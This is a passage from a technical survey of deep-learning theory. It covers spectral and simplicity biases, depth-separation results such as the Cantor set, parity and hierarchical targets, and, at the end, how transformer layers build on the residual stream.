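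*The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) shows mathematically that the time a shallow, extremely wide network takes to learn a wave of frequency k grows as k², so a wave of frequency 50 takes a hundred times as long as one of frequency 5. It also shows that a network with one hidden layer and no biases cannot represent, and so cannot learn, odd frequencies, including some very low ones.

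Spectral bias concerns the order in which a network learns frequencies, and given enough time the network in the first experiment learned all ten waves. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) describes the bias as a serious obstacle for networks that solve differential equations, whose solutions often mix a wide range of frequencies.

Frequency in input space also differs from frequency along the data. Suppose the data lie on a path that zigzags up and down across a plane, and the target is each point's height. The target oscillates rapidly along the path, but it is a linear function of position in the plane. In line with this, Rahaman and colleagues found that networks learn fast variation along the data more easily when the data lie on a surface with a complicated shape.

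Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, developed ways to measure frequency in modern image classifiers and found spectral bias on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger photo collection. On CIFAR-10, changes to training that improved test accuracy tended to produce functions that were smoother, with lower frequencies, near the examples of each class but had higher frequencies overall. A single region count or average frequency would not show this difference.

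### A linear classifier first, then more

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, compared a network's predictions with those of simpler classifiers. They first calculated how much information the network's prediction F gives about the correct label Y, written I(F; Y). They then calculated how much it still gives to someone who already knows the prediction L of a linear classifier, written I(F; Y | L). The difference,

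μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L),

is the part of the network's success that the linear classifier accounts for. If μ equals I(F; Y), the network adds nothing to the linear classifier.

One task was to tell the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from the last five. When the network first reached the accuracy of the linear classifier, μ was 80 per cent of I(F; Y). Any two classifiers that are often right will agree to some extent, so Nakkiran and colleagues repeated the calculation with an artificial classifier that was equally accurate but made random errors. With that classifier, the figure was 31 per cent. As training continued, μ levelled off and did not fall, even after the network had fitted every training label, so the network kept what it had learned first.

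On the same task, they tested how well small convolutional networks with two, four and six layers could account for the predictions of an 18-layer network. Each small network accounted for nearly all of the large network's success early in training. The amount it accounted for then levelled off, soonest for the shallowest network. When the large network reached the same accuracy as the six-layer network, the six-layer network accounted for 72 per cent of the large network's success, compared with 40 per cent for a random classifier of equal accuracy.

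The comparison is somewhat biased towards the hypothesis, because several linear classifiers do equally well on this task and the researchers picked the one that best matched the network. They did not fit the artificial classifier to the network in this way. Still, the fact that any linear classifier matches the network so well needs some explanation.

The result supports a limited notion of simplicity, in which a simple classifier gives mostly the same answers as the network on typical data early in training. Nakkiran and colleagues stress that the network's decision boundary "may be very complex" even then. They also leave open what measure of complexity rises during training. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) proposes one, called leap complexity, which reflects how many new inputs a network must use at once to make further progress. Its proof covers networks with one hidden layer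 and inputs drawn from a bell curve.

### Counting the weight settings behind each function

One explanation for why networks arrive at simple functions, when they can represent so many complicated ones, starts from the parameter-function map. This map assigns to each setting of the weights the function that the network computes with those weights. Many settings give the same function, and some functions come from far more settings than others.

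A single unit with two inputs can compute few enough functions to count by hand. Let x₁ and x₂ each be 0 or 1, and let the unit output 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero and 0 otherwise. Suppose both weights are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. The input 00 always gives 0, and the signs and sizes of the weights determine the other three outputs.

| Weights | Outputs for 01, 10, 11 | Function | Share of settings |
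|---|---|---|---|
| both negative | 0, 0, 0 | always 0 | 1/4 |
| both positive | 1, 1, 1 | x₁ or x₂ | 1/4 |
| w₁ positive, w₂ negative, w₁ larger in size | 0, 1, 1 | x₁ | 1/8 |
| w₁ positive, w₂ negative, w₂ larger in size | 0, 1, 0 | x₁ and not x₂ | 1/8 |
| w₂ positive, w₁ negative, w₂ larger in size | 1, 0, 1 | x₂ | 1/8 |
| w₂ positive, w₁ negative, w₁ larger in size | 1, 0, 0 | x₂ and not x₁ | 1/8 |

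If the functions are grouped by how many inputs they map to 1, the groups for 0, 1, 2 and 3 each have probability 1/4. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, proved that for any number n of input bits, every count from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 has probability 1/2ⁿ. Only one function outputs 0 everywhere, so with seven input bits it has probability 1/128. Seven functions output 1 for exactly one input, and that group's 1/128 is divided equally among them, so each has probability 1/896. Far more functions output 1 for about half the inputs, so each of those has a much lower probability.

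This theorem is about lopsidedness, the tendency to give nearly all inputs the same answer. Lopsided functions do not always have the shortest descriptions. In the table, for example, "x₁ or x₂" is twice as likely as "x₁", although its description is longer. Mingard and colleagues also proved that in very wide networks the bias towards lopsided functions grows with each added ReLU layer. So with random weights, depth pushes the typical function towards a constant, although it enlarges the set of possible functions.

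In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis sampled up to ten billion random weight settings for a network with seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs, and counted how often each function appeared. Seven inputs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions with a binary output, and the network can compute almost all of them. All the functions that appeared frequently had low Lempel-Ziv complexity.

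The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r). The most common function therefore appears in about 1 per cent of draws, whereas it would appear once in 3 × 10³⁸ draws if all functions were equally likely. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion draws can cover only the first ten, so the rest is extrapolated from the formula.

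A rough argument suggests that functions with shorter descriptions are more probable. Suppose that fixing K yes-or-no facts about the weights is enough to determine the function, whatever the other weights are. Then about one setting in 2ᴷ produces that function, so a function that needs fewer facts has more settings. A theorem from information theory makes a version of this argument precise. It gives an upper limit on a function's probability, and the limit halves with every fixed increase in description length. But as Mingard and colleagues pointed out in 2019, the theorem shows only that any strong bias must be towards functions with short descriptions, not that a network is biased towards some functions over others.

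### Changing the bias on purpose

A correlation between simplicity and good performance could have some other cause, so Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, varied the networks' bias toward simple functions. They used tanh networks because larger random weights push these into the chaotic phase and weaken that bias. The networks had seven yes-or-no inputs and ten layers of 40 units. With a weight scale of 1, a random network behaved much like a ReLU network, but with a scale of 8 it produced complicated functions much more often.

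Networks that started with small weights and networks that started with large weights were trained to fit 64 of the 128 inputs perfectly, then tested on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half, and a learner that picks one of these at random does no better than chance on the rest. On simple targets, the small-weight networks made far fewer errors than the large-weight ones. The small-weight networks usually ended with a function simpler than the target, while the large-weight networks usually ended with a more complicated one. On very complicated targets, both did badly.

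The large-weight networks still favour simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions are 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one, so each has a probability of about 3 in 10¹⁴. That is not enough to make simple functions common overall, because the number of functions with a description of K bits is about 2ᴷ. If each function's probability halves with every extra bit, the two effects cancel, and all levels of complexity are about equally likely in total. The small-weight networks were close to this. If the probability falls by only a factor of √2 per bit, the functions with 100-bit descriptions are together about a trillion times as likely as those with 20-bit descriptions.

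Gradient descent does not draw weights at random, so the count explains training only if gradient descent and random sampling lead to similar functions. To check, the researchers weighted each complexity level by its probability under random weights and by how well functions at that level could fit the training data. This predicted the complexity of the trained networks' functions well for both weight scales. They acknowledge that training may add other biases, which they think matter more for large language models.

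Fully connected tanh networks with layers of 200 units showed the same pattern on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Every network fitted its training images perfectly, but larger initial weights and more layers led to more errors on new images. In the chaotic phase, depth thus produced the extra complexity that Poole and colleagues had described, and that complexity made the networks less accurate.

Teney and colleagues examined which components of a network produce the bias. They drew random weights for networks with two inputs, evaluated each network on a grid over a square, and measured its average frequency, a similar quantity based on polynomials, and its compressibility. Almost every random ReLU network was simple by all three measures, at every depth and weight scale they tried. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped units, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight scale. Width did not affect complexity.

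Skip connections and layer normalisation, which rescales the values in each layer, reduced complexity or kept it stable as the weights grew. Multiplying signals together, as attention layers in current language models do, increased complexity even with ReLU. Transformers, the networks behind these models, combine all of these, but with random weights they still produced sequences of low complexity.

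Teney and colleagues also found that an architecture's complexity before training correlates strongly with its complexity after training. For contrast, they built a network in which all frequencies are equally strong under random weights. It can be trained, but the functions it learns are useless on new data.

Their measure of average frequency does not reflect steepness, because multiplying a function by a thousand leaves its average frequency unchanged. A ReLU network with large weights can therefore be simple by this measure and still have a very large Jacobian. Evaluating a network on a grid of points also cannot reveal oscillations finer than the grid's spacing.

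A function with a short description is not necessarily smooth either. The parity function is easy to describe, since it outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, but changing any single input flips its output. The next section covers how hard parity is to learn with gradient descent.

### Fewer boundaries near the data late in training

Patel and Montúfar trained a ReLU network with four layers of 200 units on 1,000 MNIST images and continued long after it had fitted them. Late in training, local complexity and the average steepness of the function over the data both fell, and the network became harder to fool with small, deliberately chosen changes to the images.

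Low local complexity provably limits a network's average steepness. But the bound also includes the Lipschitz constant, or worst-case steepness, of the later layers, which can grow exponentially with depth. The result therefore guarantees a smooth function only if that constant is not too large. In other runs, local complexity and average steepness did not always rise and fall together.

Further theorems link low local complexity to small weights and to layers that compress the data into few dimensions. In experiments, a stronger penalty on large weights usually gave lower local complexity. Patel and Montúfar say it is still an open question why ordinary training should reduce it. Their MNIST network started with weights twice the usual size, so local complexity may fall at a different time or by a different amount under ordinary settings.

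In the MNIST experiments of *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, the region count rose by 137 per cent within ten epochs of training with SupCon, a label-based method. The counts for the label-based methods slowly declined from about the twentieth epoch. This looks like a milder version of the late drop, though the regions were counted on a plane through three images, which also crosses areas far from any data.

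### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered very slightly, in a direction chosen to make the network give a wrong answer. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described such images in 2013. They are hard to reconcile with the claim that trained networks are smooth near data, because each altered image is very close to a real one.

Novak and colleagues reply that their measure concerns average sensitivity, while an attacker searches for the worst direction. For a function with d inputs and one output, a small step in a random direction typically changes the output 1/√d times as much as an equal step in the steepest direction. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a step in the steepest direction typically changes the output about 55 times as much as a random one. A network that hardly reacts to random noise can therefore still be fooled by an attacker.

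A simple function can have adversarial examples. Take a linear function, which has a single linear region, with 3,072 weights that are each 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every pixel by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves the output by about 0.006 if the signs of the changes are random, but by 0.31 if they match the signs of the weights. Adversarial examples are therefore evidence against a small Lipschitz constant, but they give little evidence about the number of regions or the length of the function's description.

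The late drop that Patel and Montúfar reported suggests that longer training can reduce the problem. They also proved that low average steepness rules out adversarial examples near a confidently classified input, but only for networks that take a single number as input, where there is no worst direction to search for.

### Random labels and rare inputs

Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2016 that ordinary networks can memorise random labels for CIFAR-10 in not much more time than they take to learn the real ones. A function that fits the random labels cannot have a short description, because storing 50,000 random choices among ten classes takes about 166,000 bits. Gradient descent can therefore find functions that are complicated in this sense, so trained networks are not always simple.

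The bias could still determine which function a network learns among all those that fit the data, and the results with random labels are consistent with this. Novak and colleagues found that random labels make networks more sensitive to their inputs, and in the experiments with seven inputs, the bias stopped helping once the target was complicated. The simplicity of trained networks therefore comes partly from the data, and a task with a lot of irregular detail should produce a network with a long description. However, even the memorising networks in the previous section had at most about four times as many regions as they started with.

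Most of these measures are averages over typical data, so they reveal little about rare inputs. If a network behaves erratically on one input in a million, that input barely affects the average Jacobian norm, local complexity or agreement with a linear classifier. In Novak and colleagues' ellipse experiments, networks were less stable away from the training images, and in Fridovich-Keil and colleagues' experiments, the more accurate classifiers had higher frequencies overall.

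In the system with seven inputs, researchers can check all 128 combinations, so they can find even rare cases. Nobody can check every possible image or text.

A simple function can also be the wrong one. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that when a hard problem seems to have a simple solution, the solution probably relies on superficial features that happen to predict the answer in the training data. Such a solution may do well on held-out examples from the same source but fail when conditions change.

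## Whether gradient descent can find functions that need depth

Trained networks may compute simple functions because their data require nothing more, or because gradient descent cannot find the complicated functions that deep networks can represent with few neurons. Theorists try to separate these explanations by choosing a target function that needs depth and asking whether training can learn it.

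### Coarse and fine detail in a fractal

*Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) studies classification tasks based on fractals, shapes that contain smaller copies of themselves. Its simplest task uses the Cantor set. The construction starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and, in each of n rounds, removes the middle third of every remaining interval. The remaining points form the positive class and the removed points form the negative class.

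A deep network can solve this task by using each block of layers to fold the two halves of the set onto each other. A network of width 10 with 2n + 1 layers, including the output layer, classifies every point correctly except in a thin margin that contains no data. If the number of layers is fixed, the width must grow exponentially with n.

Approximate success may be much easier, depending on where the negative examples lie. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz describe this with an approximation curve P(j), the share of examples that a classifier gets right if it reproduces only the first j rounds of removal. Half of the examples are positive, so the curve starts at 50 per cent. If the negative examples are spread evenly over five rounds, P rises to 60, 70, 80, 90 and then 100 per cent. If they all come from the last round, P stays at 50 per cent until that round, and a classifier that misses the finest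 detail does no better than chance.

The same curve limits the gradient at the start of training. In a network with t layers of width k and random initial weights, no weight has a gradient larger than 5(P(n′) − ½), with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds for any level n′ above log(4tk²/δ)/log(3/2) but below n. If the coarse levels carry no information, P(n′) is ½ and the gradient is zero.

The proof first shows that the network is linear within each interval where the data lie. The total length of these intervals shrinks by a third in each round, so after enough rounds it is unlikely that any unit switches inside one of them. Suppose that all the negative examples come from the last round. Within each interval, they fill the middle third and the positive examples fill the outer thirds, so both classes have the same average position. A linear function therefore has the same average output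 on both, and their effects on the weights cancel exactly. Gradient descent never changes the weights, and the error stays at 50 per cent.

The theorem applies only to extremely fine detail. For five layers of 100 units and a 1 per cent chance of failure, n′ must be at least 42. The intervals are then about 10⁻²⁰ wide, too narrow to resolve near 1 in double precision. The theorem also concerns only the exact gradient over the whole data distribution at the initial weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time and would move away from those weights. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz argue that such a flat landscape makes success very unlikely, but the theorem does not cover what happens as SGD trains the network.

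Their experiments showed a similar effect with only five rounds. They trained networks on 50,000 points from a two-dimensional version of the Cantor set. When the negative examples were spread evenly over the rounds, deeper networks did better than shallow ones, and a wide enough network with five layers made almost no errors. Accuracy fell sharply when more of the negative examples came from the later rounds. On another fractal, the Sierpinski triangle, this shift had no visible effect on wide networks, perhaps because five rounds of that fractal produce relatively few pieces.

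Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjectured that gradient-based training of a deep network will fail on any task where shallow networks can barely beat chance.

### Weak approximation as a condition for learning

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) proved part of this conjecture in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*. They consider a sequence of target functions f with values 1 and −1, where n measures the difficulty. The loss is max(0, 1 − f(x)g(x)), where g is the network's output, so a network that always outputs zero has a loss of 1. A class of networks weakly approximates the targets if, for some polynomial p, it contains networks with a loss of at most 1 − 1/p(n). This requirement is very weak, because the improvement over always outputting zero can shrink as n grows, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1/p(n).

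They prove that if three-layer networks cannot weakly approximate a target, gradient descent on a deep network cannot learn it, even if the deep network can represent it exactly. The three layers are two hidden layers and the output layer, and their width may grow faster than any polynomial in n. After polynomially many training steps, the deep network's loss has hardly changed.

The proof examines what a gradient contains. While the network's outputs are small, the derivative of the loss with respect to a weight θ is

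−E[f(x) · ∂g(x)/∂θ],

where E is the average over inputs. The gradient therefore depends only on how strongly the target correlates with the function ∂g/∂θ. At ordinary initial weights this function is not steep, and a three-layer network can approximate any function of a few inputs that is not steep. If the target correlated noticeably with ∂g/∂θ, a three-layer network could therefore weakly approximate the target. Since none can, the gradient is tiny. The weights barely move, so the same argument applies at the next step.

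Suppose, for example, that the target is 1 or −1 on alternating stripes of width 2⁻ⁿ, the pattern a sawtooth with n folds makes as it passes above and below ½. If the slope of ∂g/∂θ is at most 10, its averages on two neighbouring stripes differ by at most 10 stripe widths, and its correlation with the target is at most 5 stripe widths. That limit is about 5 millionths with 20 folds and about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ with 50. Rescaling the gradient to a fixed size would not help in practice, because a computer cannot reliably distinguish such a small gradient from zero.

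The theorem assumes a fixed number of inputs, spread uniformly over a cube, and gradient descent with the exact average gradient. The initial weights must also satisfy a smoothness condition. Standard random weights meet it with high probability if the units are differentiable. ReLU units are not, but Malach and colleagues expect the proof to extend to them. They also say that the targets are unlearnable because they are so steep. A sawtooth's exponential steepness prevents gradient descent from learning it, and is also the reason shallow networks need so many units to approximate it.

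### Parity and training by averages

Besides functions that are steep in a few dimensions, another hard target is parity, the odd-or-even function from the previous section, when only a hidden subset of the inputs counts. Parity does not need depth, because one hidden layer of ReLUs can add up the relevant inputs and apply a zigzag to the sum, but it is very hard to learn from averages.

A statistical query algorithm never sees individual examples. It can only ask for averages over the data, such as the correlation between the labels and some function, and each answer has a small error. Under uniformly random inputs, any two different parities are uncorrelated, and for a function with values between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1. The function in a query can therefore have a correlation above 0.001 with at most a million parities. With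 50 inputs there are about 10¹⁵ parities, so a query with an error of 0.001 rules out only about one in a billion. For an algorithm that does see individual examples, each example gives one linear equation about the hidden subset, and about 60 examples are usually enough to solve for it by Gaussian elimination.

Malach and colleagues proved more generally that, for a known input distribution, a statistical query algorithm can efficiently learn a class of functions at least weakly if and only if linear combinations of polynomially many fixed features can weakly approximate the class. Their example of a task that needs depth is deciding whether the number of positions where two bit strings both have a 1 is odd. A network with two hidden layers of polynomial width can compute this, but a network with only one such layer cannot even weakly approximate it. If only an unknown subset of the positions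 counts, no efficient statistical query algorithm can learn the task.

These results do not fully settle what SGD can do. In *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, Barzilai and Shamir (2026) point out that the theory lets an adversary choose the errors in the answers, whereas the noise in SGD comes from the examples. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon showed in 2020 that SGD can learn parities by training a highly artificial network on one example at a time.

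Barzilai and Shamir proved limits on what ordinary SGD can learn. Suppose the target depends on a single hidden direction in a space of d dimensions. If the gradients carry little information about that direction, the weights move almost like a random walk, and their alignment with the direction stays around 1/√d, or 0.01 when d is 10,000. For certain periodic targets, which resemble parity but take continuous inputs, the number of examples that ordinary SGD needs to train a network with one hidden layer grows faster than any polynomial in d. For parity itself, *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, 2026) reports only a strong belief that standard training of ordinary networks cannot succeed efficiently.

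### Where weak approximation is not enough

A shallow network may beat chance on a task that needs depth to be done well. In the Cantor task with evenly spread negative examples, knowing the first round gives 60 per cent accuracy, but perfect accuracy requires all five rounds. Malach and colleagues note that their theorem does not cover Eldan and Shamir's function, because one hidden layer can apparently approximate that weakly too. They leave open whether training can learn the function accurately.

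Safran and Lee (2021) found the first such case in which gradient descent provably benefits from the extra layer. In *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*, they suggest that separations like Telgarsky's are "too strong" to explain why depth helps in practice. They use a milder task, deciding whether an input with d coordinates lies within a certain distance of the origin. For one distribution of inputs, a network with a single hidden layer has a mean squared error of at least a constant divided by d⁴ unless its width is exponential in d. For another distribution, ordinary gradient descent on such a network cannot get the error below a constant in reasonable time.

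Adding a non-linear step at the output solves the problem. Gradient descent then reaches any desired accuracy in polynomial time, even though it trains only the output unit and leaves the hidden layer's random weights unchanged. This benefit comes from a single extra step, though, and does not involve exponentially many pieces.

### A target with ten levels

*Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (Ren, Wang and Lee, 2026) extends the idea to networks whose depth grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs. Each input is 1 or −1, and the target is a "deep quadratic function", built by repeatedly multiplying values in pairs.

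With 1,024 inputs there are ten levels. The first level multiplies the inputs in 512 pairs. The second multiplies those 512 products in pairs, which gives 256 products of four inputs each. The tenth level is a single product of all 1,024 inputs. The target adds up all 1,023 products with suitable weights:

f(x) = (1/√10) · Σ 2^(−(10 − l)/2) · (sum of the products at level l), for l = 1 to 10.

The learner receives only inputs and values of f, not the pairings. The products are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Level l has 2^(10 − l) products, each with a squared weight of 2^(−(10 − l))/10, so every level contributes a tenth of the variance.

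| Level | Inputs in each product | Products in the target | Weight of each | Possible products of this size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 512 | 0.014 | 523,776 |
| 2 | 4 | 256 | 0.020 | 4.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 3 | 8 | 128 | 0.028 | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 0.056 | 5 × 10⁶⁰ |
| 9 | 512 | 2 | 0.224 | 4 × 10³⁰⁶ |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 | 0.316 | 1 |

No algorithm could test 5 × 10⁶⁰ candidates to find the 32 correct products at level 5. But an algorithm can test all 523,776 pairs at level 1, where a correct pair has a correlation of 0.014 with the target and a wrong pair has none. Once it has found the 512 correct pairs, each correct product at level 2 is a product of two known quantities, and the same is true at each higher level. The candidates at each layer are products of at most two quantities, chosen from the 1,024 inputs and up to 1,023 products from the layer before. This gives about 2.1 million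 candidates per layer, however many inputs the products contain.

Each layer starts with all its weights at zero and trains on fresh examples. Gradient descent adjusts one weight at a time until it fits, then the algorithm removes weights that are too small and passes the surviving products to the next layer. Adjusting weights one at a time prevents duplicates, because after one copy of a product has accounted for its part of the target, a second copy has nothing left to fit.

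Ren and colleagues proved that a network with 11 such layers learns any deep quadratic function of 1,024 inputs to any desired accuracy, with high probability. The number of examples, the width and the running time are all polynomial, but the polynomial is large. For an error of 0.1, the formula gives roughly 10³⁶ examples per layer if its unspecified constant is 1. This is probably far more than necessary, because an average over a million examples has noise of about 0.001, which is small enough to distinguish the correct pairs at level 1.

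They proved that shallow networks, with any fixed number of hidden layers, have a root-mean-square error of at least ¼ once the number of inputs, d, is large enough. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1. The proof replaces each unit's activation function with a polynomial, which turns the network into a polynomial of degree much smaller than √d. Such a polynomial cannot capture any product of √d or more inputs. With 1,024 inputs, √d is 32, and the products of 32 or more inputs, at levels 5 to 10, account for 60 per cent of the variance.

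This lower bound assumes smooth activation functions, such as tanh, and weight matrices that stretch no vector by more than a very small power of d. Without these assumptions the claim is false. The product of k inputs depends only on their sum, so k ReLUs in one layer can compute it as a zigzag function of that sum. Each level then needs 1,024 units, and a single hidden layer of 10,240 ReLUs computes the whole target exactly. This network's weights are far above the theorem's limit. So the target needs depth only if the weights are moderate, as they usually are at initialisation.

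The theorem also requires a large number of inputs, d. If all unspecified constants are set to 1, the stated bound on the polynomial's degree falls below √d only when d exceeds about 10⁴⁹, even for one hidden layer. The example with 1,024 inputs illustrates the mechanism, but the theorem does not establish that shallow networks fail at that size.

The learned function is far from simple by one of the measures in the previous section, sensitivity to noise. If each of the 1,024 inputs flips with a probability of 1 per cent, the correlation between the old and new outputs is only about 0.43. The products at level 1 mostly stay the same, but those at levels 9 and 10 become almost unrelated to their old values. A function can therefore be very sensitive to noise and still be learnable if some of its parts are much less sensitive.

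### Learning a grammar from labels alone

*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) studies a different kind of hierarchy, generated by an artificial grammar called a random hierarchy model. The grammar replaces a label with s symbols, then replaces each of those with s more, and so on for L levels. Every symbol has m permitted replacements, and the grammar picks one at random each time. The learner sees only the final string and the label.

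Two groups of symbols are synonyms if the same higher-level symbol can produce both. Synonyms have the same statistical relation to the label, so a layer that learns to predict the label from one group gives nearly the same output for all synonyms. The layer has thus learned folding from data, and the next layer receives a shorter string in which the differences between synonyms have almost disappeared.

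Suppose m = 4, s = 2 and L = 5, so each string has 32 symbols. Producing a string takes 31 replacements with four choices each, so each label has 4³¹, or about 5 × 10¹⁸, different strings. A five-layer network can map all the strings for a label to the same answer by merging four alternatives at a time.

According to the theorem, a convolutional network with L layers can learn such a grammar from about mᴸ examples, ignoring smaller factors, which is 1,024 in this case. Earlier work estimated that the number of examples shallow networks need grows as m to the power sᴸ, which is 4³² here, or about 2 × 10¹⁹. That estimate is based on experiments and informal arguments, so the advantage over shallow networks remains a conjecture.

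The proof requires groups that are not synonyms to differ noticeably in how well they predict the label. The guaranteed difference shrinks with distance from the label, to about 1/32 of its starting size after five levels with m = 4. This is why the number of examples grows as mᴸ. Randomly chosen rules meet the requirement with high probability for the sizes the proof covers, but an adversary could choose rules that violate it. The network also has a built-in advantage because its layers match the grammar's tree. As with the deep quadratic function, the proof applies to networks trained one layer at a time.

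### Starting with exponentially many regions

Gradient descent might make more use of depth if it started from a network that already folds its input space. In ordinary training, a tiny change in the weights usually shifts the boundaries between linear regions without creating new ones, so the gradient contains no information about how to increase the number of regions.

Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2025), in *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization and During Training*, therefore restricted the weights of a network with four units per layer. Each layer computes a tent whose peak can move left or right, and training adjusts the positions of the peaks instead of the weights themselves. Wherever the peaks are, d layers produce 2ᵈ linear pieces. The output adds together the waves from all the layers, with smaller weights for the later, faster waves.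 If all the tents T are symmetric, the sum approaches a parabola:

x² = x − T(x)/4 − T(T(x))/16 − T(T(T(x)))/64 − …

Each additional term doubles the number of pieces and divides the largest error by four. After this restricted stage, the researchers let the weights vary freely and continued with ordinary training.

The experiments tested networks with five hidden layers on four smooth curves between 0 and 1. The table gives the lowest mean squared error in 30 runs. Averages would be misleading, because about half of the ordinary networks collapsed when all the units in some layer stopped responding.

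| Target | Ordinary initialisation and training | With the restricted stage | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| x³ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁸ | about 270 times |
| x¹¹ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.9 × 10⁻⁷ | about 25 times |
| quarter of a sine wave | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁸ | about 890 times |
| tanh(3x) | 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.8 × 10⁻⁸ | about 840 times |

The folded starting weights and the restricted training stage both helped, since networks that started with the folded weights but skipped the restricted stage reached an error of 7.6 × 10⁻⁷ on x³. With only ten training points, the error on points between them was 3 to 43 times lower than with ordinary training. On a function of two inputs, the cube of the distance from the origin, the error fell from 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.5 × 10⁻⁶.

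Milkert and colleagues tested the method on image classification by replacing the fully connected layers of VGG-16, a standard image classifier, and retraining them on ImageNet. Their version was ahead early in training, but both versions ended with about the same accuracy. The researchers suggest that this kind of task may not need very precise decision boundaries.

The curve-fitting results also do not show that exponential growth is necessary. Five layers give only 32 pieces. By the usual formula for the best fit with straight pieces, an error of 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ on x³ corresponds to about five well-placed pieces, and 7.9 × 10⁻⁸ to about nineteen. A single layer with the same total of 20 units could in principle supply nineteen. Most of the improvement could therefore come from using units that ordinary training wastes, rather than from anything that only a deep network can do. The experiments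 show that gradient descent can preserve and improve a folded structure on targets for which the coarsest waves matter most.

### Signal at every level

In the learnable targets that need many layers, the labels carry information about the lower levels that the network can use before it has learned the higher ones. Hierarchy alone does not make a target learnable. If the deep quadratic function consisted only of its 32 products at level 5, every product of one or two inputs would have zero correlation with it, and the layerwise algorithm would have no signal from which to learn the first level. *Noise Sensitivity and Learning Lower Bounds for Hierarchical Functions* (2025) proves more generally that composing non-linear functions of separate, independent inputs makes the result so sensitive to noise that statistical query algorithms cannot efficiently learn it when the labels may contain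 errors.

Training data can also supply the missing signals directly. Daniely (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, considers examples that carry many labels, some simple and some complex, such as an image with labels for curves, wheels and cars. If each label is a simple function of simpler labels, training a network with skip connections one layer at a time learns all of them efficiently, without information about which labels depend on which. The hierarchy can be as deep as any efficient computation requires, which is far more than the logarithmic depth of the deep quadratic function.

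Daniely thinks the same targets are probably impossible to learn without the intermediate labels, because the top label could be the output of a cryptographic function. He suggests that the internet gives language models a huge number of labels at many levels of difficulty, and that this partly explains their success. This is a hypothesis about real data that the proof does not test.

Gradient-based training can therefore find some functions that make heavy use of depth, including ones that fold an exponential number of different inputs together. It succeeds when the function is hierarchical and each level has a detectable effect on the labels. It fails on a sawtooth or a fine Cantor set, where all the signal lies in the finest detail. The proofs by Daniely and by Ren and colleagues apply to training one layer at a time, mostly with specially designed networks. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi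 Li also proved that deep networks can learn certain hierarchical functions in a setting where layerwise training can fail, but Ren and colleagues point out that this proof relies on a highly specialised algorithm. Theory has not yet settled whether ordinary training of all layers together finds the same hierarchies, so the evidence has to come from trained networks.

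## How much of their depth large language models use

Most of the region counts come from small ReLU networks. Large language models are transformers, which have no linear regions to count, so researchers have measured how much their layers depend on one another. In ordinary pretrained models, many layers depend only weakly on one another, but transformers can learn to use their depth when a task requires it.

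### Layers that add to a running sum

A transformer splits text into tokens and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Each layer adds two vectors to it. Attention computes one from the streams of this token and earlier ones, and a small network called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) computes the other from the token's own stream. In symbols,

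hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + aₗ + mₗ,

where h is the stream, a the attention output and m the MLP output. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

Transformers are not piecewise linear. Attention multiplies signals together, each sublayer rescales its input to a standard size, and most of their MLPs use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU.

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a layer need not build on the one before it. Suppose the stream holds h, one layer adds f(h), and the next adds g(h + f(h)). The second layer builds on the first only if g(h + f(h)) differs meaningfully from g(h). If the two are almost the same, the layers could run in parallel with nearly the same result.

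The running sum also weakens later layers. If every layer adds a vector of length 1 in an unrelated direction, the sum has a length of about 2 after 4 layers and 8 after 64, so the vector added by the next layer falls from a half to an eighth of the sum's length. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) says that deep layers drift towards doing nothing for this reason. Larger weights in later layers could compensate, but the usual penalty on large weights discourages that.

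### Skipping and removing layers

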